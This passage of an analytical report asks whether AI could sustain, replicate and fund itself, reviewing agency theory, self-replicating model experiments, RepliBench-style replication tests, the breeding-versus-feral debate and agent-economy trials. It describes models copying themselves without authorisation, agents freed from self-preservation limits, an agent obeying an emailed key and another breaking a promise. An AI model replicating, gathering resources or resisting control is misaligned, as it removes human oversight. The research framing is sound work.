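Under a set of conditions Q, each state affects how the other changes, so these two equations can't show which side is acting. The paper adds a third equation, Δp = H_T(S), where p is a condition within Q that the agent can change during some period T. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips fall in almost the same way. The dive is an action because the diver's own muscles changed the relevant condition, having solid ground underfoot.

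Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models in *Transforming Agency* and conclude that the models fail individuality and normativity, and partly fail interactional asymmetry.

On individuality, they argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity. People train it and maintain the machines it runs on, and answering a question doesn't change its parameters. It isn't even obvious whether the system is the text being processed, the parameters, or the processors, which work the same way whatever program they run.

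On normativity, they argue that nothing is at stake for the model. Developers choose the loss function and the rewards, and a wrong answer does the model no harm. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. This is no longer true, since reasoning models often go back and correct a step in the middle of an answer. Their main argument still holds, because the standard a model uses to correct itself comes from its training.

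They judge models more favourably on interactional asymmetry. A model starts writing when prompted, and what it writes is mostly a reaction to the prompt. But each fragment becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model's own output partly steers what it does later.

None of these failures depends on the model's size. A model with a thousand times as many parameters would still get those parameters from its developers and would still lose nothing by being wrong. But the conclusion that a language model is not an agent does depend on the theory behind it, as Barandiaran and Almendros recognise. Philosophers who think that a mind is a system for drawing inferences from representations of the world can readily call a language model an agent.

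### Agents with memory, tools and files they can edit

Few people now use a language model without software around it. Barandiaran and Almendros consider five kinds of addition: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation with other agents. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to act. They think the additions make an agent less reactive but don't correct the failures of individuality and normativity.

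Memory gives some reason to doubt that verdict. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on the same code for a week. Without memory, on Monday it tries the same fix that crashed the program on Friday. With memory, it avoids the mistake, so its past activity has changed how it behaves. Some agents can also rewrite a file that describes who they are and how they should act, and the software gives this file to the model at the start of every session. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built agents of this kind in *OpenLife* but claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" for them.

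Such an agent does fairly well on interactional asymmetry. It can wake on a schedule, decide what to do, pick its tools and change the schedule. The fact that people started it doesn't count against it, since animals don't start their own lives either.

Individuality is harder to rule out here than it was for the bare model. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for a kind of individuality above the level of metabolism. A person is partly a network of habits, which persist because the person keeps acting on them. An agent that reads its notes, acts on them and revises them in light of the results has something similar. But the notes stay on the disk even if the agent never runs again, whereas a habit fades without practice. The agent also does not make the parameters, which determine most of its behaviour. In the equation above, the agent has added little to R(C) beyond its notes.

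Normativity is the hardest condition for these agents to meet. Suppose an operator gives an agent a budget and shuts it down when the money is gone. Overspending then has a consequence for the agent, but the operator made the rule and could cancel it, whereas nobody can cancel a bacterium's need for food. A defender could reply that people also get many of their norms from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms count if the individual internalises them and is then affected by success or failure. An agent that wrote its budget into its own description and organised its work around it might qualify. The 2024 verdict probably still holds for today's agents, but it now depends more on what counts as internalising a norm than on any plain fact about the software.

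*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) uses a rival test of agency that deliberately does not require life or autopoiesis, and its results are quite different. The test is whether a system's actions and goals always reflect what it has learned as an individual, what it can do, and the environment it is in. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time fell short, but thought that combining a memory-based design with tools for doing science might produce an agent.

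Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also think that a single-celled organism's responses depend on its kind and not on what it has learned as an individual. A bacterium, the model agent for Barandiaran and colleagues, would therefore fail van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test for agency, while an AI with a good memory might pass. Yet the bacterium would still maintain itself, and the AI would still need someone to replace its processors. Agency is therefore separate from the ability to sustain oneself, and progress on memory and tools is mainly relevant to agency.

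### Is it a weakness to have nothing to lose?

The condition of normativity rests on what philosophers call precariousness, the idea that a living thing falls apart unless it keeps working to prevent this. *Naturalizing relevance realization* explains that an organism must constantly draw energy from its environment to replenish its enzymes and other constraints. The amounts can vary a good deal, but if the replenishing stops, the organism dies. This is why food can be good for a bacterium and poison bad for it without anyone having to decide so.

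A stored model has no such problem, because its developer can save the parameters to a disk, leave them for years, and load them again with nothing lost. Bacterial spores can also lie dormant for years, which makes the contrast with organisms slightly less sharp. But spores eventually decay, whereas a digital file can be copied perfectly any number of times.

Much of this durability comes from people's work. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and argue that each depends on which features of a system are fixed from the outset and which need continual upkeep. Their example is a glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life. In this game, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on or off at every step. The glider must keep re-forming itself as it moves, and a collision can destroy it. The grid and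 the rules never wear out, because they are part of the game's definition.

Disks fail, and processors last only a few years. If this hardware is counted as part of an AI system, the system is as precarious as an organism, except that people hold off its decay. Someone who calls a stored model permanent is taking its disks and power supply for granted, like the grid in the Game of Life.

Barandiaran and Almendros see the model's durability as a weakness, because a system with nothing to lose has no norms of its own. But durability is clearly an advantage for survival. An AI population with good backups could lose half its data centres and still restore every model, or wait out an interruption in its energy supply that would kill an animal. Cotra's definition of a self-sufficient AI population doesn't require any part of the population to be fragile.

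Precariousness might still matter as a motive. Evolution has equipped every organism to seek what it needs, because those that didn't died out. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, points out that intelligence doesn't in itself motivate behaviour, so a very capable model might have no inclination to secure its own electricity. But that inclination could come from something other than need. An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to keep running because it can't pursue the goal while switched off. People could also instruct an AI to maintain a power station.

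### How closed does a system have to be?

No organism is fully self-sufficient, which is the most obvious objection to these theories. Animals breathe oxygen that plants release, people can't make their own vitamin C, and a newborn kitten would die without its mother. Theorists of self-maintenance accept this. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, note that Rosen's closure to efficient causation goes together with openness to materials. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, go further and give the world a constitutive role in agency and development. Even the loop of repair can be incomplete. *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology* works through a diagram of one of Rosen's systems in which one component can't be repaired, and its failure triggers the death of the cell.

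If people count as self-maintaining although they need farms and parents, one could ask why AI doesn't count although it needs power stations and chip factories. The theorists have a good answer for the chip factories. A cow eats grass it didn't make, but it grows its own stomach. Electricity is something like food for an AI system, but processors are more like organs, and the system doesn't make them itself.

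Hossaini compares viruses with bacteria. Both carry genetic information, but a virus can't process energy and reproduces only inside living cells. Today's AI is more like the virus. Such dependence can last a very long time, as it has for viruses, but only while there are hosts. One can apply a removal test to AI by asking what the system would still produce, and for how long, if all human labour stopped.

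The answer also depends on how much one counts as the system. No single person could make all the tools and medicines that keep a modern human alive, though humanity as a whole can. No AI model will ever contain a chip factory, but Cotra's definition covers the whole population of AIs together with its industry. At that scale the machines could form a closed loop even if none of them could maintain itself alone.

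A more radical reply is to drop biology and ask only that the system keep operating indefinitely. "Indefinitely" excludes López-Díaz and Gershenson's flame, which continues for a while but goes out when the wax is gone. Every physical part of an AI population eventually wears out, so a population that runs indefinitely without help must come close to closure, R(C) = C. Even someone who cares only about whether the machines keep working therefore has to accept this part of Rosen's theory.

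An industry of robots could replace its worn-out parts without the other features of this organisation, such as a membrane, norms of its own, or parts that decay when idle. These features may well be essential to life. Rosen, for instance, rejected the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, an abstract machine that builds copies of itself, as a model of living systems. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, he did so because modelling life this way conflates a universal computer with a universal constructor and mixes up causes that he kept apart. Even if Rosen was right, an automated industry might be an equally poor model of life and still keep making processors.

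Critics could argue that only lifelike systems are robust enough to last. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe flatworms that lose their heads when exposed to barium and then grow new heads that tolerate it. The worms had never faced this problem before, yet the new heads differ in the activity of only a handful of genes. An industry without people would also run into faults that nobody had planned for, and rigid machinery might not cope. But engineers handle such faults by reasoning about them and redesigning the part, and reasoning is what scaling has improved most. No one has shown whether an industry could survive on reasoning alone or would also need the kind of flexibility that flatworms have.

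### What the theories would establish

If the theories of closure are right, the present-dependence claim is true because an AI system's constraints don't form a loop without people.

Theories of closure support the insufficiency claim only in part. Closure is a relation among all the parts of a system, so making one part more capable doesn't guarantee it. This supports little more than the claim's trivial, literal reading. The theories describe a condition that a finished system must meet, but not how systems come to meet it, so they can't settle whether rising capability would ordinarily lead people or AIs to achieve closure. Evolution reached closure in cells without foresight. Engineers with capable AI might reach it on purpose, and the theories describe what they would have to build.

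The stricter theorists give the impossibility claim some support. Jaeger's title says that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents". Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoiesis can occur only where components transform one another as molecules do, which would seem to exclude software and perhaps factories. But their argument, like Jaeger's, applies to self-sufficient AI only if running an industry requires an organism or an agent.

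Others who start from biology distinguish less sharply between organisms and machines. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency is not restricted to living organisms. López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that having a purpose of one's own is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

Hossaini warns that if self-maintenance depends more on organisation than on intelligence, fairly stupid machines that gathered their own energy and built their own replacements could spread like an invasive species long before anyone built a superintelligence. Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and audits of energy use across digital networks to detect any machines that had started doing so.

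## Can AI systems reproduce and evolve without people?

Hossaini's comparison with an invasive species assumes that machines can reproduce. Any computer can copy a file, and several research groups have observed AI systems making working copies of themselves, but people supplied the computers in every case. The ability to reproduce also doesn't imply the ability to evolve, because a system that copies itself perfectly can't evolve.

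### One description, two uses

In the 1940s von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. If the machine follows a plan, its offspring needs the plan too, so the plan would seem to have to contain a plan of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using a single plan in two ways. A constructor follows the plan to build the new machine, then a copier duplicates the plan without interpreting it, and the duplicate goes into the new machine. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

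The scheme also explains which mistakes offspring can inherit. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* separates the core of von Neumann's machine, which does the building and copying, from an optional extra part. A mistake in the description of the core produces a machine that cannot reproduce, so the mistake is not passed on. If the mistake is in the description of the extra part, the core still works and can copy the mistake into every later generation.

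### A language model that trains its successor

A language model ordinarily can't read its own parameters, so it can't copy itself by outputting them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) avoids this problem by using von Neumann's scheme, in which a system is built from a stored description. Here the description is a string of text that Hintze calls the genome. In the simplest version, the genome is a 1,791-byte Python program that the model writes out when prompted with "Let there be life!"

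Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs this genome as a program. Running it produces a training script, which builds a new network of about 1.2 million parameters and trains it on one short text, the prompt followed by the genome. The genome therefore serves as both program and training data. The box then prompts the trained network and draws its reply one byte at a time. That reply becomes the next genome, and the cycle repeats.

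Mutations arise in the last step. The network assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it occasionally picks a wrong one. The box supplies the programming language, the processor and the rules, but it never inspects a genome or determines what the offspring will be. Hintze compares its role to that of physics and chemistry for a cell.

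Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, and Hintze followed its descendants for three generations, drawing 20 offspring from each parent. The three generations had 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 offspring all contained fatal errors. One misspelled a file name, so the box couldn't find the finished network.

That makes 43 exact copies out of 60, or about 72 percent. Since every mutation was lethal, a parent with k offspring leaves on average 0.717k that can reproduce. To keep its numbers up, a lineage needs

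k > 1 / 0.717 ≈ 1.4

offspring per parent. If every parent had two, the population would grow by about 43 percent per generation on average. A lineage founded by a single model would still have a chance of (0.283 / 0.717)², or about 16 percent, of dying out through bad luck.

Longer genomes are harder to copy without errors. If errors are independent, the observed rate is about one wrong byte in 5,400. At that rate, only 16 percent of copies of a 10,000-byte genome would be perfect, so each parent would need more than six offspring to average one perfect copy. A better-trained network could make fewer errors.

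Lethal mutations can't show whether offspring inherit changes, so Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs." All 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Writing a working genome requires a fairly capable model. Hintze described the box to nine leading models, and five wrote genomes whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also succeeded, but none of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. Scaling therefore does seem to help with one part of self-maintenance, designing a replicator.

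### What selection keeps and what it loses

Evolution also requires that some variants leave more descendants than others. To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze deliberately built a poor one that copied itself exactly only 5.5 percent of the time. Its settings, such as network size and how fast it learned, depended on 48 lines of comments, so mutations in the comments could change the settings slightly without breaking the program.

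A population of 100 organisms then competed. Each received 40 trillion arithmetic operations, used some for its own training, and used one trillion of the remainder to produce each offspring. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion operations, leaving enough for 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be expected to be exact copies. It was barely replacing itself, and in the next three generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. But after 16 generations the rate of exact copying had risen to 92 percent, almost entirely because of two mutations that spread through the whole population.

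In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources their training used. A mutant that barely trained its network became the parent of nearly all the next generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Replicators can also adapt to a task. One lineage carried a 64-letter controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Selection on the score produced a perfect controller in 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics processor. An ordinary search program that mutated the same controller improved about as fast, so the language model did not speed up adaptation.

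Traits that selection did not act on decayed. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success, and after 300 steps 26 of them contained errors. In the block-catching lineage, even the replication machinery deteriorated, and each copy took twice as many resources to make, because selection depended only on the game score. A lineage of replicating AIs could be expected to lose useful skills and any safety training in the same way if these didn't help it leave copies.

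### Why an exact copy cannot evolve

An agent with access to its own weight file, which stores the model's parameters, can reproduce much more simply by copying the file and starting a second instance. This takes few resources, but the system can't evolve this way because every copy is identical.

The reason follows from an equation by the population geneticist George Price. When offspring are identical to their parents, the change in the average value of a trait over one generation is

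Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring each individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. If all the individuals are copies of one file, they all have the same z and the covariance is zero, however much w varies. A copy that lands on a fast machine may multiply more than one on a slow machine, but the speed belongs to the machine, and the offspring don't inherit it.

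This holds only for the weight file. An agent that keeps notes and edits its own instructions could include both when it copies itself, passing the changes to the next generation. Hintze proposes a similar scheme, in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts that it inherits and varies. Hintze did not test the scheme, and nobody has yet shown that such a lineage evolves.

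Hintze did try adding random changes to the weights during copying. The experiment ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations on the block-catching game. The viable organisms improved from 50 percent to an average of only 57 to 60 percent. At the highest rate, most populations died out because damage built up faster than selection removed it. Twelve others survived because each independently acquired the same two-byte change, which switched mutation off by turning the mutating instruction into a comment. Organisms with this change had no defective children, so their descendants took over and evolution stopped. When Hintze barred identical children from reproducing, all 80 further populations went extinct.

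These replicators are tiny, but Hintze also tested whether a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B (600 million parameters), could reproduce by teaching a child. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion fragments of text, far too much for any genome to carry, so the parent generated text and a new network learned to match the parent's predictions. After two billion fragments, the child copied the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of the parent's.

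Training that child takes about two days on a rented data-centre processor and costs $100 to $200. Training a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on a consumer graphics card. The smallest model that wrote a working genome is 45 times the size of the one Hintze taught to reproduce. For now, the models that can evolve with little computing are too small to do much, while more capable models need far more computing to reproduce unless they copy themselves exactly.

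### How well do real agents copy themselves?

In the best-known early result, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems, including one with only 14 billion parameters, could produce running copies of themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The systems already had access to their weight files and a suitable computer, so the trials mostly tested system administration skills.

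An agent that had escaped its developer would have much more to do. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the job into four abilities: getting hold of its own weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them. It covers these with 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute ran the tasks in sealed environments, often with simulated payment services and cloud companies. In the first results, the best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task, but on only nine with the hardest versions of the tasks.

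AI models have quickly improved since 2023 at the skills needed to replicate themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a subset of 11 evaluations, while two models passed 60 percent by the summer of 2025. These two were better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute had not seen a model spontaneously attempt to replicate.

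The tests are better at ruling out replication than at proving it possible. A model that fails a necessary task probably can't replicate in the wild, but one that passes every task separately might still fail to combine them. An agent with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four consecutive stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. It would do far better if it could retry unnoticed, and worse if defenders caught its first mistake, but detection is hard to simulate. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try.

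Anthropic has since tested whether models can replicate from end to end. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could do so in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled. Even so, Anthropic thinks small models may be only months from being able to replicate on household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

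Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s. A capable model could add the ability to deal with obstacles its makers never foresaw. Most worms spread only until somebody repairs the flaw they depend on, whereas an agent might look for another way to spread.

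The rise in RepliBench scores and the newer results suggest that scaling, together with better training and software around the model, has made it much easier for AI systems to copy themselves. Both sets of tests supplied working computers and networks, so they give little evidence about whether an AI could replace those machines.

### Breeding or going feral

Biologists disagree about how soon copying might lead to uncontrolled evolution. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems may soon emerge whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment with nobody in charge.

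Their argument doesn't require AI to be more intelligent than people. Viruses and bacteria evade human control without any intelligence, because attempts to kill them leave the resistant ones to multiply. Imperfect attempts to delete self-copying AI could likewise favour the copies that are hardest to delete. AI could also evolve faster than organisms. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, explains that such systems could pass on what they had learned and redesign themselves deliberately, rather than depend on random mutations.

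The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in July with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of Boudry's argument, compares today's AI to livestock because developers keep the helpful, obedient versions and retrain those that misbehave. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which software agents rewrite their own code, one of the cases close to an ecosystem. Boudry still counts it as breeding because its designers chose the programming tests that decide which agents leave offspring.

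Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls all the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and some people will select for the ability to attack computers or evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people with bad intentions is still breeding, and that medieval farmers also changed their crops without central direction. The harm would come from human purposes, a familiar problem, rather than from blind selection for survival.

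Another disagreement is whether AI developers can keep control of what they select, as livestock breeders do. Breeders select for milk or wool, traits that hardly affect whether they can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could make their systems harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which may conceal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders selected dogs for millennia without understanding their genes. Chess programs have also become much stronger without becoming harder to control.

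The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, while AI agents can write code and use the internet. Boudry has a better case about present conditions. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and, in security tests, without authorisation. But if those copies have identical weights and don't vary in any other way, then by Price's equation they can't evolve, however many there are.

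Hintze's population experiment resembled a very small ecosystem inside a sandbox, because its only measure of success was leaving viable offspring. Selection made the replicators much better at copying themselves within 16 generations. Boudry expects that a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to appear, but a simple program that spreads well could do damage without any drives. Hintze warns that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is already feasible.

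Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. One natural measure would be the average number of working copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it, similar to the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for diseases. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies away if it is below one. A growing outbreak can evolve if the copies also differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies. RepliBench doesn't measure this number, because the number depends on defenders as much as on the model.

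Both sides want to prevent an outbreak. Müller and colleagues call for complete human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If some escaped, Boudry would expect a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and the hosts of these agents would be computers that people build and run.

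### Could people and AI become one individual?

Evolution has sometimes reduced independence. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when separate reproducing units join to form a larger one. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and some insects into colonies. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence between humans and AI could bring about another such transition.

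*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Even if people used AI all the time, the partnership would count as a new individual only if the partnership itself reproduced. It would have to produce new partnerships that resembled it, so that selection could favour some over others.

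*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes several ways this might happen. AI lineages that reproduced on their own could form alliances with people, as two microbes once did to form the complex cell. Alternatively, parents could hand down AI systems shaped by their own use, so that children inherited a particular AI as well as their parents' genes. A third possibility involves companies, which compete but don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a firm's routines and knowledge, somebody could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and recreate much of the original firm.

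Today's language models do not reproduce or evolve without people. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models persist and change without having offspring. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and the conditions for a new kind of organism are demanding. A family passing on its software subscription would not meet them.

Rainey's account still offers an evolutionary version of Cotra's idea that AI could gain power while remaining dependent. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate. Such a partnership might sustain itself for a very long time, but it would fail the removal test because without people the AI would lose its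 energy and its means of reproduction.

### More copies, the same machines

Hintze considers the objection that a language model can't be self-sustaining because it depends on machines and code that it doesn't make. Hintze replies that viruses borrow nearly all their machinery from their hosts yet still evolve. This is a good defence of the claim that these models reproduce, but it doesn't show that they could outlast people, which Cotra's definition requires.

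A standard model from ecology separates what copying can do from what it can't. Let n be the number of running copies and K the number of machines they could occupy. Each copy tries to make others at rate b, but only attempts that reach an unoccupied machine succeed. People or accidents remove copies at rate d. Then

dn/dt = bn(1 − n/K) − dn

If the copying rate b is greater than the removal rate d, the number of copies settles at n = K(1 − d/b), where K is the number of available machines. Copies will occupy half the machines if copying is twice as fast as removal, and 95 percent if it is 20 times as fast. No rate of copying can raise n above K.

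Greater capability raises b, as the replication tests show. It can also raise K for a time, because a model that runs on a television box can use more of the existing hardware than one that needs a data centre, and an agent with money could rent machines. But if all human labour stopped, K would fall as the power went off and the hardware wore out, and n would fall with it.

Evolution wouldn't necessarily push such a population toward making its own machines. One of Hintze's lineages, under selection for efficient and accurate copying, reduced the resources needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold and discarded part of its own network in the process. While people keep supplying computers, a replicator that used its resources to build chips would leave fewer copies than one that moved to the next machine. Selection favors only traits that help now, so it wouldn't prepare the population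 for a future shortage. An AI capable of planning could prepare for one, but it would still need a way to produce energy and hardware, which the ability to copy itself doesn't provide.

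## Can an AI agent earn enough to keep itself running?

An agent that can't make hardware can still rent it. If it earned enough to cover the rent, it would no longer need a sponsor, although people would still run the data centre and the power station that supplies it. This falls far short of Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, but it would change how an AI system is funded, which is part of the reorganisation that scaling alone supposedly won't bring about. Whether an agent covers its costs is also fairly easy to measure, and several groups tested this with real money in 2026.

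### Four levels and a budget

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. A Level 1 agent can browse the web, write code and work through long tasks, but a sponsor pays for everything. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds, buys its own computing and earns at least as much as it costs to run. A Level 3 agent would survive the loss of any single machine because other copies would keep running. A Level 4 agent could also change its strategies and software as conditions changed.

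An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its average expected revenue. C_inf is the cost of inference, the computation a model uses to read and write, which providers usually price per token (a fragment of text). C_tool is the cost of outside software and data, and C_cloud is the cost of servers and storage. C_tx is the cost of transaction fees, mainly on cryptocurrency payments, since an agent can't easily open a bank account. C_retry is the money wasted when the agent fails and has to try again.

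This list suits an agent that sells digital work. For an agent that runs a shop, it would also need to include stock, rent, wages and advertising. If people helped the agent without pay, it would need to include the value of their time.

Breaking even on average doesn't guarantee survival, because an agent with a small reserve can run out of money during a bad spell. If its balance rises by μ dollars a day on average, with random daily swings of typical size σ, and it starts with B dollars, the chance that it ever goes broke is roughly

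P ≈ e^(−2μB/σ²)

An agent that starts with $600 and gains an average of 50 cents a day, with daily swings of about $20, would have a 22 percent chance of eventually going broke. If it only breaks even on average, it will go broke sooner or later. Even a rich agent would run on somebody else's computer, and the owner could switch it off regardless of its balance.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that allow a rough calculation. MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 a week. A developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within one week. At that rate, the agent would have about $32 left before the costs of tools, hosting and failures, which would erase the surplus if they added more than 19 percent to the running cost.

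The two figures come from different systems, and nobody has shown that M2.5 could have earned the $200 or that the blogging agent cost only $168 to run. The posts earned about ten cents each, so the income depended on a platform continuing to pay for very large amounts of machine-written text.

### Six agents on an allowance

In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, to test whether they could cover their own running costs. Five used commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the sixth used a smaller model that ran locally. None had an assigned task. Every call to a model reduced the budget, and running out counted as death.

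No agent earned enough to keep itself running before the $600 starting balance ran out. On 9 May the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day to keep the agents running.

The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book that an agent called sami had compiled from its own essays. The $5 equals eight hours of the allowance, or less than 1 percent of the starting balance. The researchers present the sale as a sign that an agent can start earning on its own initiative, though they call the amount negligible.

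People created accounts for these agents, repaired failures and made technical changes that the agents asked for. Many websites require users to give a phone number or solve a puzzle meant to keep software out, so an agent often can't sign up without help. Early on, the software woke an agent every five minutes. Most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep, so the researchers had to lengthen the interval.

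The researchers also told the agents that they were artificial life and removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The agents then acted much more on their own initiative but didn't support themselves. Many of their attempts to make money failed because platforms blocked them or readers ignored mass-produced posts. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

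Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and an online world built for human users. They also noticed that models that are competent at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding the problems they would need to solve to survive. This resembles the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, and it matters more for an agent that nobody assigns work to. The models in OpenLife were already several months behind the frontier by the end of 2026, so its results are a poor guide to what the newest models could earn.

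### A small economy that ran down

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes an experiment that put six identical agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a closed world for up to 25 days. The agents had no websites to sign up for and no customers to find. Each started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day to stay active and 0.08 for every model call, and stopped for good at zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day were worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and software checked the answers. Agents could also talk, vote and give each other energy, but nobody told them what strategy to follow.

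The main comparison covered 12 such worlds. Their agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They also made 18,349 model calls and accumulated 791 days of activity between them, which at the stated prices comes to

18,349 × 0.08 + 791 × 3 ≈ 3,841 units

Earnings therefore covered about a quarter of costs. Even with free inference, the agents would have run out of funds, because the daily charge alone came to 2,373 units. At their average rate of spending, the initial 38 units would have lasted almost 8 days. The agents lasted 11 days on average, so working gave them about three more days.

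There was enough paid work to cover every agent's costs. Six agents together spent about 29 units a day, and the best-paid puzzle alone paid 34, but they didn't solve enough puzzles. We can learn little about the real economy from the ratio of income to costs, because Zhang and Shang chose the prices, but it does show that the agents produced too little even in a world with no sign-up barriers.

The agents were better at organising than at earning. They made 86 transfers, and 30 times a gift kept an agent active for another day when its balance had fallen below the next daily charge. In a separate world without paid work, they held discussions and elections but transferred nothing. Gifts only move energy between agents, so they can keep one agent running longer but can't make up a shortfall across the group.

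In six of the 12 worlds, an elected agent decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the elected agent had no power and software assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the elected agent this power increased inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined access to work with energy holdings, but it reduced the number of days on which nobody received work. One candidate promised another a puzzle in return for support, but after winning gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

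Zhang and Shang then varied the conditions in 12 further worlds. In four of them, removing an instruction to survive made little difference, and all the agents still ran out of energy. Making energy symbolic, so that a zero balance no longer stopped an agent, cut transfers to one, compared with 41 in the matched worlds. The agents still competed for puzzles, so evidently only their mutual aid depended on a real threat of running out.

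### What freelance work would pay

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures whether agents can do work that clients have paid for. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and music. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but the median cost was $200. Human experts compare each AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

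The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, more than a sixfold increase in less than a year.

Neither body reports profit, but their spending caps allow an estimate. If an agent spends C on every project and clients accept a fraction p of them, each accepted project costs C/p. The agent at least breaks even when the average price of an accepted project is C/p or more.

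| Agent | Automation rate | Spending cap per project | Highest cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |

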